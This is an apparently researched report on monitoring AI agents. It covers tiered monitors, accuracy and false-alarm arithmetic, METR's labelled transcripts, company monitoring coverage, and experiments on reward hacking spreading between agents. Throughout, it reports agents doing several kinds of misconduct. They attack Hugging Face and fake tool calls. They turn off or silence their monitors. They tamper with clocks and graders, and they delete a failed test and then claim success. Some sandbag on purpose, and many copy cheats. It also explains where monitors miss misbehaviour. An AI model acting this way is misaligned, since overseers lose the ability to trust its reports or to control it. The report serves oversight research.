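Chains of thought were very revealing in the Hugging Face attack. Inc. Russia reports that Zack Korman, who runs the monitoring company Embroidery, considers such reasoning the most reliable sign of trouble and compares it to malware that announces itself. Agents' reasoning may not stay this revealing. Anderson expects developers to train agents to work together under limits on how much they can write, which could lead them to write messages that are harder for people and monitors to understand.

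Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A monitor can use a small classifier, called a probe, to look for patterns in them. The company Goodfire sells a product that does this, and argues that internal signals are harder to fake than outward behaviour. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which a business using another company's model over the internet usually doesn't have. Such a business would have to rely on the developer.

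It is also hard to know what a probe has learned to recognise. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, agents collude because they receive a private instruction to do so, and they see exactly what honest agents see until that point. A probe trained on these agents might detect the instruction instead of the intention to collude. It could then miss agents that learn to match one another's prices without being told to, as the Claude sellers did in Anthropic's tests.

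### AI monitors or network logs

The strongest reason to use AI monitors is that groups of agents can produce more text than people can read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes the material that Wijk and colleagues had to analyse when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. The message board had left about 1.2 million file fragments, and many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. If the transcripts averaged one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all. The investigators spent about $400,000 on AI models to analyse the material. Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, said they couldn't have understood it otherwise, according to Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?*.

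AI monitors may also notice problems for which nobody has written a rule. *Agentic Monitoring* (Congdon, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of Claude agents that each watch one part of the company's system for managing code. Anthropic keeps its conventional alerts but says the agents find subtle and unfamiliar faults that the alerts miss. However, Anthropic was describing its own product, and these agents monitor software, not other agents. An agent that watches only one part could also miss a pattern that runs across all the parts, just as a separate monitor for each of the supplier's agents would.

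Technology blogger Simon Willison is sceptical of AI monitors. According to Inc. Russia, he worries that a malicious agent might suspect that another AI is watching and try to deceive it. He would rather rely on detailed network logs and conventional analysis tools, and thinks that both OpenAI and Anthropic watched their networks too loosely. Inc. Russia and Cadena 3 are second-hand sources, and both report that about 12,000 agents coordinated in the July incident, ten times the investigators' figure.

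The incidents of 2026 give Willison some support. Conventional security tools raised all three alerts at OpenAI, and similar monitoring at AISI uncovered the attack on the open-source project. Network logs also come from equipment that agents don't normally control, whereas agents have more influence over their own transcripts. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that at least 96 transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation contained successfully faked tool calls.

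But this wasn't a fair comparison, because OpenAI had not switched on its AI monitors for those tests. The alerts also came without an explanation. The responders who let the test continue in June might have stopped it if they had also read the agents' reasoning. Network logs alone would be of little use to the electricity supplier, because they would show agents contacting the customer database, which the agents are supposed to do.

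Avery Pennarun, who runs the networking company Tailscale, holds a similar view to Willison's. He sees nothing fundamentally new in the problem and would control agents' network access the way companies already control people's. The supplier could, for example, let each agent open only the records of customers who have contacted it that day. That would prevent most of the extra look-ups, whatever the reason for them, and leave monitors less to detect.

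The results of the two approaches can also be checked against each other. If a transcript shows ten external connections and the network log shows forty, someone should investigate, even if the AI monitor reports no problems.

### A fast filter, a stronger model and a person

Few operators could afford to have a powerful model examine every action, and the agents would spend much of their time waiting for it. Tiered monitoring uses cheap checks for easy cases and saves the expensive ones for doubtful cases. A well-documented example is Watcher, a commercial monitor for coding agents introduced in February by Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception and other misbehaviour in AI models.

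Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a monitor, Watcher, that checks agents' actions in three stages. Fixed rules first approve or reject the simplest actions, such as reading a file. A fast, cheap model then checks the rest and passes anything doubtful to a stronger model, which makes the final decision. Out of 10,000 actions in Apollo's own work, the rules would settle about 5,500, the fast model would pass about 600 to the stronger one, and Watcher would stop fewer than ten.

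Both models score actions from 1 to 10 by how much control the user would lose. Running tests scores 1, while restarting a shared service and killing colleagues' jobs scores 7. By default, Watcher stops actions that score 6 or more. An action can score highly before it has done any damage, as when an agent gives itself administrator rights its task doesn't require.

Apollo Research's *Watcher*, a guide for companies, describes a tool of the same name that monitors AI agents. Depending on its settings, Watcher either rejects a dangerous action and tells the agent why, or asks the engineer to approve, reject or change it. Slower monitors read longer stretches of each session in the background to look for problems that no single action would reveal, such as an agent drifting away from its task. When one finds a problem, Watcher can add a reminder to the text the agent sees.

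A tiered system catches a dangerous action only if every stage flags it. If the fast filter model passes on 98% of dangerous actions and the stronger model recognises 95% of those, the system catches about 93%. A better final model can't catch actions that the filter never passed on, so the filter should pass on too much rather than too little. Apollo says that it chose its filter model partly for this reason. In the company's own tests, Watcher caught 93% of the most serious failures inserted into real sessions.

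The default settings use OpenAI models for the filter and Anthropic models for the final decision. Apollo has found that GPT models tend to be too suspicious and Claude models too ready to trust their own reasoning. Mixing them makes an agent and all of its monitors less likely to share a weakness.

Watcher would probably still miss what the electricity supplier's agents were doing. Its default rules approve read-only actions, such as looking up a record. Its background monitors assess one session at a time, and no single session would contain anything odd. Apollo's companion tool shows failures and trends across an organisation, but it draws on sessions that the monitors have graded, so a small rise in harmless-looking actions might not appear there. The supplier would have to add its own count of record lookups, pooled across sessions.

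Human reviewers are the scarcest part of the system. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a job shared among five agents can produce five requests for approval where one agent would have produced one, and that tired reviewers start to approve without reading. Filtering helps a great deal, but if each of the supplier's 45 agents took 1,000 actions a day and Watcher stopped one in 1,000, reviewers would still face 45 cases a day. An engineer who sees them one by one could easily miss that several agents have tried the same thing, unless the monitor groups related cases before sending them for a decision.

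## How accurate are AI monitors, and what do false alarms cost?

How many of those 45 daily cases would be real depends on how good the monitor is and on how often the agents misbehave. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 transcripts, of which 20 contain misbehaviour. It flags 16 of the 20, along with 49 of the 980 innocent ones. Four figures describe the result:

| Figure | Meaning | In this example |
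|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all transcripts that contain misbehaviour | 20 of 1,000, or 2% |
| True positive rate | Share of real cases that the monitor flags | 16 of 20, or 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of innocent cases that the monitor wrongly flags | 49 of 980, or 5% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are real | 16 of 65, or 25% |

Precision matters most to the person who reads the alarms, but a monitor's developer can't promise a figure for it because it depends on the base rate, which differs between companies.

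A monitor's true positive and false positive rates both depend on where the operator sets the alarm threshold. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Researchers compare monitors across all thresholds using AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor gets 1.

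### METR's labelled transcripts

Measuring these rates requires transcripts for which people already know the right answer. In October 2025, METR (2025) released a dataset called MALT for this purpose. Its 10,919 transcripts come from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. They are mainly used to test whether monitors can detect reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

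The 103 examples of reward hacking are natural, meaning nobody told the models to cheat. METR found them by looking for suspicious scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and having AI models sort transcripts, and people then reviewed each one. METR found no natural examples of serious sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag in various ways without getting caught. Claude often mentioned these instructions in its chain of thought, which would have made the sandbagging too easy to detect, so METR had another model edit the mentions out. The dataset has 1,505 of these prompted runs.

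Reviewers confirmed that 1,014 transcripts were harmless. METR presumes that another 8,229 are harmless too but estimates that 6% of these, nearly 500, are mislabeled. It therefore tested monitors only on transcripts that people had reviewed. Otherwise, correctly flagging a mislabeled transcript would have counted as a false alarm.

METR's monitors were ordinary language models with a simple prompt. The software split each transcript into chunks, repeated the opening messages in every chunk so the monitor knew the task, and asked the monitor for a score from 0 to 10 and a reason. The best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a false positive rate of 5%, they caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. METR chose 5% because its researchers could check about that many false alarms during an evaluation.

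Some of the misses were surprisingly basic. An agent that was supposed to speed up a program instead tampered with the clock, so the program appeared to run a thousand times faster. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers. METR's monitors also failed to flag a few obvious cases during its evaluation of GPT-5.

Hiding the agents' chains of thought made little difference to how well monitors detected reward hacking, which usually leaves evidence in the agent's code. It made sandbagging harder to detect, because an agent that fails on purpose can produce the same work as one that tries and fails. METR warns that monitors might have to compare an agent's results across many tests to notice sandbagging, and that some cases may never be detectable from transcripts.

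The way METR collected its examples probably makes the monitors look more accurate than they are. Reward hacking was more likely to get into the dataset if it produced an odd score, contained a telltale word, or had already been noticed by an AI model. Subtler cases may still be among the transcripts that METR presumes harmless.

### The rerun with newer models

Hall and Thompson repeated the test in October 2026. They used GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had tested, and added GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other models refused to do the work. At a false positive rate of 5%, the strongest monitors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

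Every monitor caught one case in which o3, an older OpenAI model, was told to build a system for solving programming problems, found that it could edit the function that graded its work, and changed it so that every answer passed. The monitors missed some trickier cases, though. Hall and Thompson also found that the harder they tried to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they had to sift through.

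OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of reward hacking in the rerun. GPT-5 was also METR's best monitor a year earlier, when the top result was 87%, so newer models may not explain the improvement. METR publicly released only 7,179 of its transcripts, so the two tests may have used different samples. There are also so few examples of reward hacking that each transcript changes the result by about a percentage point or more. For sandbagging, OpenTools gives a range of 71% to 81%, which suggests little or no progress since METR's 78%.

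Hall and Thompson added a second dataset, made up of risky actions that agents had taken for users in the real world. These actions are closer to what a company's monitor has to read than METR's test tasks are. They conclude that the models they tested are not good enough when catching nearly every case is very important, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

### Whether the rates hold elsewhere

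Monitors tend to do worse on long transcripts. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines several datasets of reward hacking and reports that the four strongest monitors were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on MALT and a similar dataset than on four other sources. MALT's transcripts are long and full of tool calls, like those from real agent work, so tests on short questions and answers will overstate a monitor's accuracy. False positive rates also vary between monitors. GPT-5 Nano, the small model that *ORBIT* uses to block actions, rated many harmless answers as suspicious.

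Honest failures also cause false alarms. An agent that misreads its test results and claims success can look much like one that cheated. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) compares the two and finds that a more capable monitor separates them better. But the paper's target for a good result still allowed false alarms on up to 20% of honest failures. If agents honestly failed at 10% of their tasks and a monitor only just met that target, honest failures alone would produce false alarms on 2% of all transcripts.

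The true positive rate also depends on the agent being monitored. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a monitor with a false positive rate of 2%, caught 86% of the cheating by gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, but only 61% of the cheating by models that had received character training. These results are from one set of coding tasks, with the chains of thought hidden. An operator that switches to a new agent can't assume that its monitor will work as well as before.

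Sandbagging may be much harder to detect than the 80% suggests, because MALT's examples come from a model that was following instructions. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe a contest in which one team trained five models, some of which performed below their ability under certain conditions. Another team could question the models, examine their internal activity and train them further, but still could not reliably tell which ones were sandbagging.

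All the MALT transcripts also come from single agents, and METR labelled each one separately. If several agents split an attack among themselves, reviewers using this method would label every transcript harmless, and a monitor that flagged them would be scored as raising false alarms. MALT therefore can't show how well a monitor would detect such attacks.

### When nearly every alarm is false

When most transcripts are innocent, a monitor with a false positive rate of 5% can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain serious misbehaviour. A monitor with a true positive rate of 80% catches 80 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which makes 4,995 false alarms. Only 80 of the 5,075 alarms are real, so the precision is about 1.6%.

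If each alarm takes a person ten minutes to check, checking all of them would take about 850 hours, or 21 working weeks. That is more than ten hours of reading for each real case found, and the monitor would still have missed 20 cases. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%. MALT is too small to confirm a rate that low, because a monitor with that rate would flag, on average, less than one of MALT's 1,014 harmless transcripts.

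The same monitor looks much better when misbehaviour is common:

| Base rate | Real cases caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 2% | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |
| 4% | 3,200 | 4,800 | 40% |
| 20% | 16,000 | 4,000 | 80% |

Base rates vary widely with the setting and with what counts as misbehaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of evading a monitor, and about 2% a severe case of misrepresenting success. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that the tests were converted. Outright sabotage is probably much rarer, so monitors for the most dangerous behaviour are likely to have the worst precision.

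OpenTools, citing Hall and Thompson's work, reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. A monitor that catches 80% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of good ones would reach that precision only if 4% of all transcripts were bad. If bad transcripts were rarer, a larger share of its alarms would be false.

A second check helps a great deal, which is why tiered systems pass doubtful cases to a stronger model. Suppose the second model recognises 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of innocent ones. It keeps 72 of the 80 real cases that reach it and about 100 of the 4,995 false alarms. Precision rises from 1.6% to 42%, and a person could check the remaining 172 alarms in about 29 hours. However, the system now misses 28 of the 100 real cases instead of 20.

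This calculation assumes that the two models make independent errors, but they may well misjudge the same transcripts. If the first model's false alarms are mostly honest failures that look like cheating, the second might wrongly flag 40% of them instead of 2%. It would then pass on about 2,000 false alarms along with the 72 real cases, and precision would be only 3.5%. An operator should therefore measure the second model's error rate on transcripts that the first model has flagged.

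False alarms also change how people behave. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who applied methods from aviation and nuclear safety to AI companies. They expect tired reviewers to remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. A rule against a rare disaster may catch nothing for years, so it would be among the first removed.

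### How to measure misbehaviour with an inaccurate monitor

A monitor whose alarms are mostly false can still help to estimate how common misbehaviour is, because an operator who knows how often the monitor is wrong can correct for it. The share of transcripts that it flags is made up of real cases and false alarms:

flag rate = true rate × true positive rate + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

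Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

In the example, the monitor flagged 5,075 of 100,000 transcripts, or 5.075%. Subtracting the 5% false alarm rate leaves 0.075%, and dividing that by 75% gives the correct answer of 0.1% without anyone having to read the flagged transcripts.

The calculation is exact only on average. The number of false alarms would typically vary by about 70 from one batch of 100,000 transcripts to the next, almost as many as the 80 real catches. This gives a standard error of about 0.09 percentage points, so one batch would barely be enough to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from zero. Ten million transcripts would reduce the standard error to about 0.01 points.

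More transcripts don't help if the operator has the wrong error rates. Here is what happens when the operator assumes 80% and 5% but the monitor's actual rates are slightly different:

| Actual true positive rate | Actual false positive rate | Alarms | Estimated rate of misbehaviour (correct answer: 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 5,075 | 0.10% |
| 70% | 5% | 5,065 | 0.09% |
| 80% | 5.1% | 5,175 | 0.23% |
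| 80% | 4.9% | 4,975 | −0.03% |

When one transcript in 1,000 contains misbehaviour, an error of ten percentage points in the monitor's true positive rate has little effect on the estimated rate of misbehaviour, but an error of a tenth of a point in its false positive rate more than doubles the estimate or makes it negative. Even a test on all of MALT's 1,014 confirmed harmless transcripts would measure a false positive rate of 5% only to within about 1.3 points either way. The estimated rate of misbehaviour would then be uncertain by almost two percentage points. That is too imprecise for misbehaviour this rare, but precise enough to tell whether agents oversell their success in 2% of sessions or 20%.

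When misbehaviour is rare, people need to check the alarms to estimate the number of cases. In the two-stage example, they would read 172 alarms and confirm 72 real cases. The two models together catch 72% of real cases (80% of 90%), so dividing 72 by 0.72 gives an estimate of 100 cases. The false positive rate no longer affects the estimate, because the readers have removed the false alarms. But an error in the true positive rate matters more than before. If an operator assumed that a monitor caught 86% of cases when it really caught 61%, as could happen with the two kinds of agent in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, the operator would underestimate the number of cases by 29%.

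Neither method detects a kind of misbehaviour that the monitor never flags. To find those cases, people would have to read a random sample of the transcripts that the monitor didn't flag. With 28 missed cases among nearly 100,000 transcripts, they would have to read about 3,600 transcripts on average to find each case.

Sudden changes are easier to detect. If 700 agents in a batch of 100,000 joined an attack like the one on Hugging Face, and the monitor caught 80% of them, it would raise about 525 more alarms than usual. That is more than seven times the typical variation between batches, if the false alarms are independent. Counting alarms can therefore reveal group misbehaviour even when few individual alarms are real. But the count would also jump if the company changed its agents or gave them unfamiliar work, so somebody would still have to read some transcripts to find the cause.

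### How much OpenAI and Anthropic monitor

A monitor can't catch misbehaviour in transcripts it doesn't read. If it reads half of a company's transcripts and catches 80% of the misbehaviour in that half, it catches 40% of all misbehaviour, assuming that misbehaviour is equally common in the other half.

OpenAI reports much higher coverage for its internal coding agents. According to the Oxford and SaferAI analysis, one of OpenAI's most capable reasoning models reviews about 99.9% of their traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes. SecurityBrief New Zealand adds that the uncovered traffic comes mainly from custom or local setups. The monitor receives the whole conversation, including the chain of thought and every tool call, while people see only the cases it flags. This protects employees' privacy, but it prevents the reviewers from finding out what the monitor has missed.

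According to AiNews, the system used GPT-5.4 and had reviewed tens of millions of agent runs. It caught every incident employees had reported and others they had not. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish the true positive rate, because employees report only what they notice. False alarms are a problem at this scale even for an excellent monitor, since a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 of them in ten million runs.

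The 99.9% also applies only to internal coding work, not to tests like those that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A company can monitor almost all of one activity without monitoring a more dangerous one at all.

Agents can reduce monitoring coverage themselves. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes several cases in which an OpenAI agent started new work with monitoring turned off, so the monitor still covered the agent but not the new work. In another case, an agent suppressed a monitor's alerts, and the monitor kept recording findings that no person received. OpenAI said in October that it was closing this gap and planned to automatically shut down any category of work without adequate monitoring.

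Anthropic has reported lower coverage. According to the security blog rud.is (2026), the company's August Risk Report says that a monitor read roughly half of the text its agents processed. A second stage removed false positives and passed about 50 agent runs a week to researchers, who read them by hand. The Oxford and SaferAI analysis gives a figure of about 30 summaries a week. Anthropic also acknowledged that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring, but described them only in an unpublished version of the report.

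These figures may already be out of date. The Risk Report covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents, but did not give the share of traffic this represents.

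A team that reads 50 cases a week would need more than three weeks to read the 172 alarms in the two-stage example, and almost two years to read the 5,075 alarms it would get without the second stage. The number of people reading can therefore limit a monitoring system as much as the accuracy of its models.

### When an alarm comes too late

Both companies have mainly used offline monitoring, so their alarms come after the agents have acted. Whether 30 minutes is too long depends on how much time passes between the first sign of trouble and the harm. A half-hour delay would have mattered little in the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents spent days preparing. But an agent can delete a database in seconds, and an alarm half an hour later can only help people limit the damage.

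Even when an action is reversible, delay makes it harder to undo. Help Net Security points out that the monitor's warning can arrive after a colleague has approved an agent's code and added it to the company's main codebase. Engineers can remove the code, but by then other agents may have built on it. A serious alarm may also have to wait for someone to review it. At OpenAI, only alerts at the highest severity level notify the security team immediately. The company gave a lower rating to two cases in which agents weakened monitoring, and neither run stopped automatically.

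AiNews reports that OpenAI plans to move towards blocking high-risk actions before they happen. False alarms then do more harm, because each one interrupts legitimate work. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a session and a blocking monitor judges each one independently. With a false positive rate of 5% per action, the monitor would interrupt more than 99% of harmless sessions at least once. Even at 0.1%, it would interrupt almost 10%.

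An operator can avoid many of these interruptions by blocking only actions that it can't undo. It can also make more actions reversible. For example, if deleted files stay in a recovery folder for a day, a warning that arrives after 30 minutes still leaves time to restore them.

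## Do agents report one another, and does catching a violation stop its spread?

Other agents have often seen the misbehaviour before an alarm reaches a person, because they read the same files and messages as the agent responsible. They act as extra monitors if they object or report it, but they may also copy it, and one violation can then turn into hundreds before anyone reads the first alert.

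### Whistleblowers among 100 agents

Both happened in an experiment that Paglieri and others ran at Google DeepMind, which Kumari (2026) describes in *Can AI agents police each other?* The team asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to work like researchers at a conference and prove 71 mathematical problems. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the reasoning. They had a public board, private messages, a channel for reporting bugs and a shared library of every accepted proof. The instructions required genuine proofs.

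The agents had correctly solved 37 problems when one of them found a weakness in the automatic checker that let false proofs through. The checker accepted that agent's false proof, so the library published it and other agents could read how it worked. Some saved the trick in their notes, and some shared it in private messages. The trick spread through the group in about 27 minutes, and agents used it to claim all 34 remaining problems.

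Only 14% of the agents cheated, and about a third of those had followed the rules at first. Another 24% acted as whistleblowers without being told to, while 62% never noticed the cheat. One whistleblower found the trick in the library after losing a difficult problem. It warned others, filed bug reports and eventually refused to work until somebody repaired the system. Another tested the weakness, raised it on the public board, filed a report and left the simulation. Others proposed stricter checks or argued that the cheating agents should lose their credit.

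The whistleblowers outnumbered the cheating agents but didn't stop them. They couldn't remove a false proof, reopen a problem or block another agent, and nobody read the bug reports as they came in. The rules also rewarded speed, because the first accepted proof closed a problem to the other agents. When a whistleblower stopped work in protest, it left the remaining problems to agents that were willing to cheat.

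This is a case study of one group, so the 24% doesn't show how often agents in general would report their peers. The study also can't show whether the warnings kept some agents from cheating, which would take a comparison between groups with and without warnings.

### How agents respond to an accepted cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, made such comparisons in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Vaid fixed the predictions and the analysis before each experiment. Every agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Vaid instructed the agents not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or reporting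 the faulty test, or it could cheat by making the code pass.

Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' code submissions from the previous round, in which software had labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

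The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the influence of the teammate, because only the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. This sentence alone made cheating much more common. A later experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. The share of agents that cheated was 44% with none, 96% with one, and 100% with three. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%.

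By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when it could see an accepted cheat. A model that cheated 3% of the time could still show no cheating in 84 cases by luck, but a model that cheated as often as the OpenAI models could not.

Agents also copied cheats more often when other agents had written them (48 of 84 cases) than when the experimenters had (11 of 84). This supports Anderson's suspicion that ideas invented for an experiment spread less easily than those that arise in a real group. Researchers who write the bad example themselves may therefore underestimate how far cheating would spread.

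The effect persisted when Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record, in the same conversation as the first. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the gap almost disappeared, at 39% and 32%. An operator might therefore reduce further cheating by replacing agents that have seen a cheat, provided the replacements don't inherit the whole conversation.

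### Permission or method

Agents may copy a cheat for two reasons. They may take an accepted cheat as permission, because it shows that the system tolerates what the instructions forbid. It also shows an agent whose correct code keeps failing how to write code that passes. Clearly labeling the cheat "rejected" should remove the permission, but agents can still see the method.

Several of Vaid's experiments separate the two by changing one part of what the agent sees:

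| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No cheat, and no statement about what gets accepted | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| No cheat, but a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A teammate's cheat, with no label and no statement | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| The cheat labelled as accepted, without the statement | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| The cheat and the statement, without a label | 74 of 84 (88%) |
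| The cheat labelled as accepted, and the statement | 81 of 84 (96%) |

A statement of permission without a method led many agents to devise their own cheat. Having a cheat with no sign of approval also led most agents to break the rule. The rows come from three experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but cheating was clearly most common when agents had both permission and a method.

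Vaid puts more weight on permission. Agents copied an accepted cheat far more often than a rejected or unlabelled one, even when only the label on the code changed. In their written reasoning, they often cited the acceptance as their reason for copying. Vaid also trained a probe on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to recognise when the model had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant explicit permission, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and an unlabelled one 0.35, but the margins of error overlap, so the probe adds little evidence.

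Other results fit the method explanation better. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. When Vaid showed a working cheat to agents that worked alone, without saying where it came from, the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 of 60. Telling them that an accepted teammate had written it made no further difference. But 12 of 60 is far below the 54 of 84 in the table, so the method alone doesn't explain everything either. An unlabelled cheat in a team's record also shows that a teammate broke the rule, which may make agents that see it more willing to break the rule themselves.

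### When a reviewer rejects the cheat

The labels in most of these experiments came from software that checked only whether code passed the visible tests. In one experiment, Vaid had an AI reviewer read the code instead. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which is better than any monitor did on METR's transcripts. Yet when other agents saw these cheats in the record, nearly all labelled as rejected, 59 of 172 cheated too.

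The reviewer ran on the same model as the agents it reviewed. The model could therefore recognise a cheat as a reviewer and still write one when it had to pass a test. A developer can't assume that a model good at spotting violations will avoid committing them.

The reviewer did reject almost all of the cheats, which may be what an operator cares about most. But each copied cheat is another one the reviewer could miss. If 1,000 agents see a rejected cheat and 34% of them cheat, a reviewer that misses one cheat in 172 will accept about two. Agents are much more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat than a rejected one, so those two could cancel much of the benefit of the review.

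Withdrawing an acceptance helped only partly. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the decision and that the agent responsible had been penalised, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The line mentioned both the reversal and the penalty, so it's unclear which of them changed the agents' behaviour.

### Warnings work best before the cheat is accepted

Honest agents had more influence than the labels did. In teams with one cheating agent and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 of 80 cheated. After a second warning, 2 did. A message from the cheating agent in favour of its method had no effect.

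Timing made a large difference. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, but 82% cheated if it already showed the cheat as accepted. This may partly explain why the DeepMind whistleblowers failed. The library contained only accepted proofs, so the system had already approved any false proof an agent found there.

Where a warning appears may also matter. When an honest agent left a note in the record above its own code, saying it had stopped work, 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 without the note. In that test the cheat had already been accepted, so the note's lateness could also explain its weak effect.

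Honesty without an explanation can increase cheating. When agents saw that six honest teammates had failed the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. They may have inferred from the failures that honest work wouldn't pass.

Vaid then tested warnings in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours and no work carried a label. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat appeared to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% after three rounds.

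Most of the first 11% must have cheated for reasons other than copying, because the planted agent had only six neighbours, about 3% of the agents that could be influenced. Seeing honest neighbours fail is a likely reason. Results also depended heavily on the problem. In the networks that worked on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The 30% figure therefore shows how far cheating can spread under favourable conditions and isn't a reliable estimate for other settings.

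The same caution applies to all of Vaid's results. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Language models, not people, made the final decision on which submissions counted as cheating. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and Vaid has a stake in a start-up that builds simulations of groups of agents.

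### Which models copy their teammates

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on coding tasks until the models cheated, then showed examples of their code to 14 other models. After seeing ten examples from one of the small models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its own submissions, while GPT-5.5 cheated in less than 1%. In Vaid's tests, by contrast, the OpenAI models copied and the Claude model didn't.

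The two papers don't contradict each other, because they tested different versions of the models on different tasks and cheats. The rankings also shifted within Hu and colleagues' results. GPT-5.5 almost never cheated on first attempts, but when agents that had failed at first could see the test results and try again, it cheated in 15% to 25% of those cases, close to the 18% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.7.

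The style of the cheat also mattered. The cheats that spread most looked like ordinary supporting files, while Claude Opus 4.7 copied much less, at 19%, from another source whose cheats looked out of place in the code. A low copying rate can also mean that a model failed to understand or reproduce the cheat, which may be why most of the smaller models hardly copied at all. That explanation doesn't fit Claude Opus 5.5 in Vaid's tests, because it identified the faulty test every time.

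Hu and colleagues also calculate when a rare cheat will spread through a chain of agents that learn from one another's work. Suppose a small share x of the submissions that passed the tests are cheats, and each new agent sees k of these submissions. The chance that it sees a cheat is about k × x. Let θ be the probability that an agent that sees one cheat then cheats successfully, and u the probability that an agent passes honestly when it sees none. In the next round, the share of cheats is roughly

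(k × θ / u) × x

The factor in brackets works like the reproduction number of a disease: cheating spreads if it is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. If agents see five examples, copy a cheat 10% of the time and solve 80% of problems honestly, the factor is about 0.6. If the problems are harder and agents solve only 30% honestly, the factor rises to about 1.7, and a 2% share of cheats grows to about 9% in three rounds.

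Cheating is therefore most likely to spread on difficult work, because there are few honest solutions to dilute the cheats. In the experiments, cheating increased along some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard problems, even after the original source had left. Code comments justifying the cheat also became more common and more persuasive from one agent to the next. In the DeepMind group, the cheat also took over the problems that nobody had yet solved honestly.

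Cheating can also win an agent more influence. Hu and colleagues had a coordinating agent assign each task to one of four coding agents, based partly on their past results. Several of the models they tried as coordinator chose the cheating coder more often than an otherwise identical honest one. If the coders share their work, the others also see more cheating as a result.

### Refusals and silence in the Hugging Face attack

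During the Hugging Face attack, agents had no official channel for reporting one another, and a large group was already breaking the rules. Wijk and colleagues found a few objections in the transcripts. One agent concluded that another had probably uploaded malicious datasets, called this malicious activity and decided not to take part. Another agent had obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's servers, but decided on ethical grounds not to use it. It still continued to explore the company's systems with stolen credentials.

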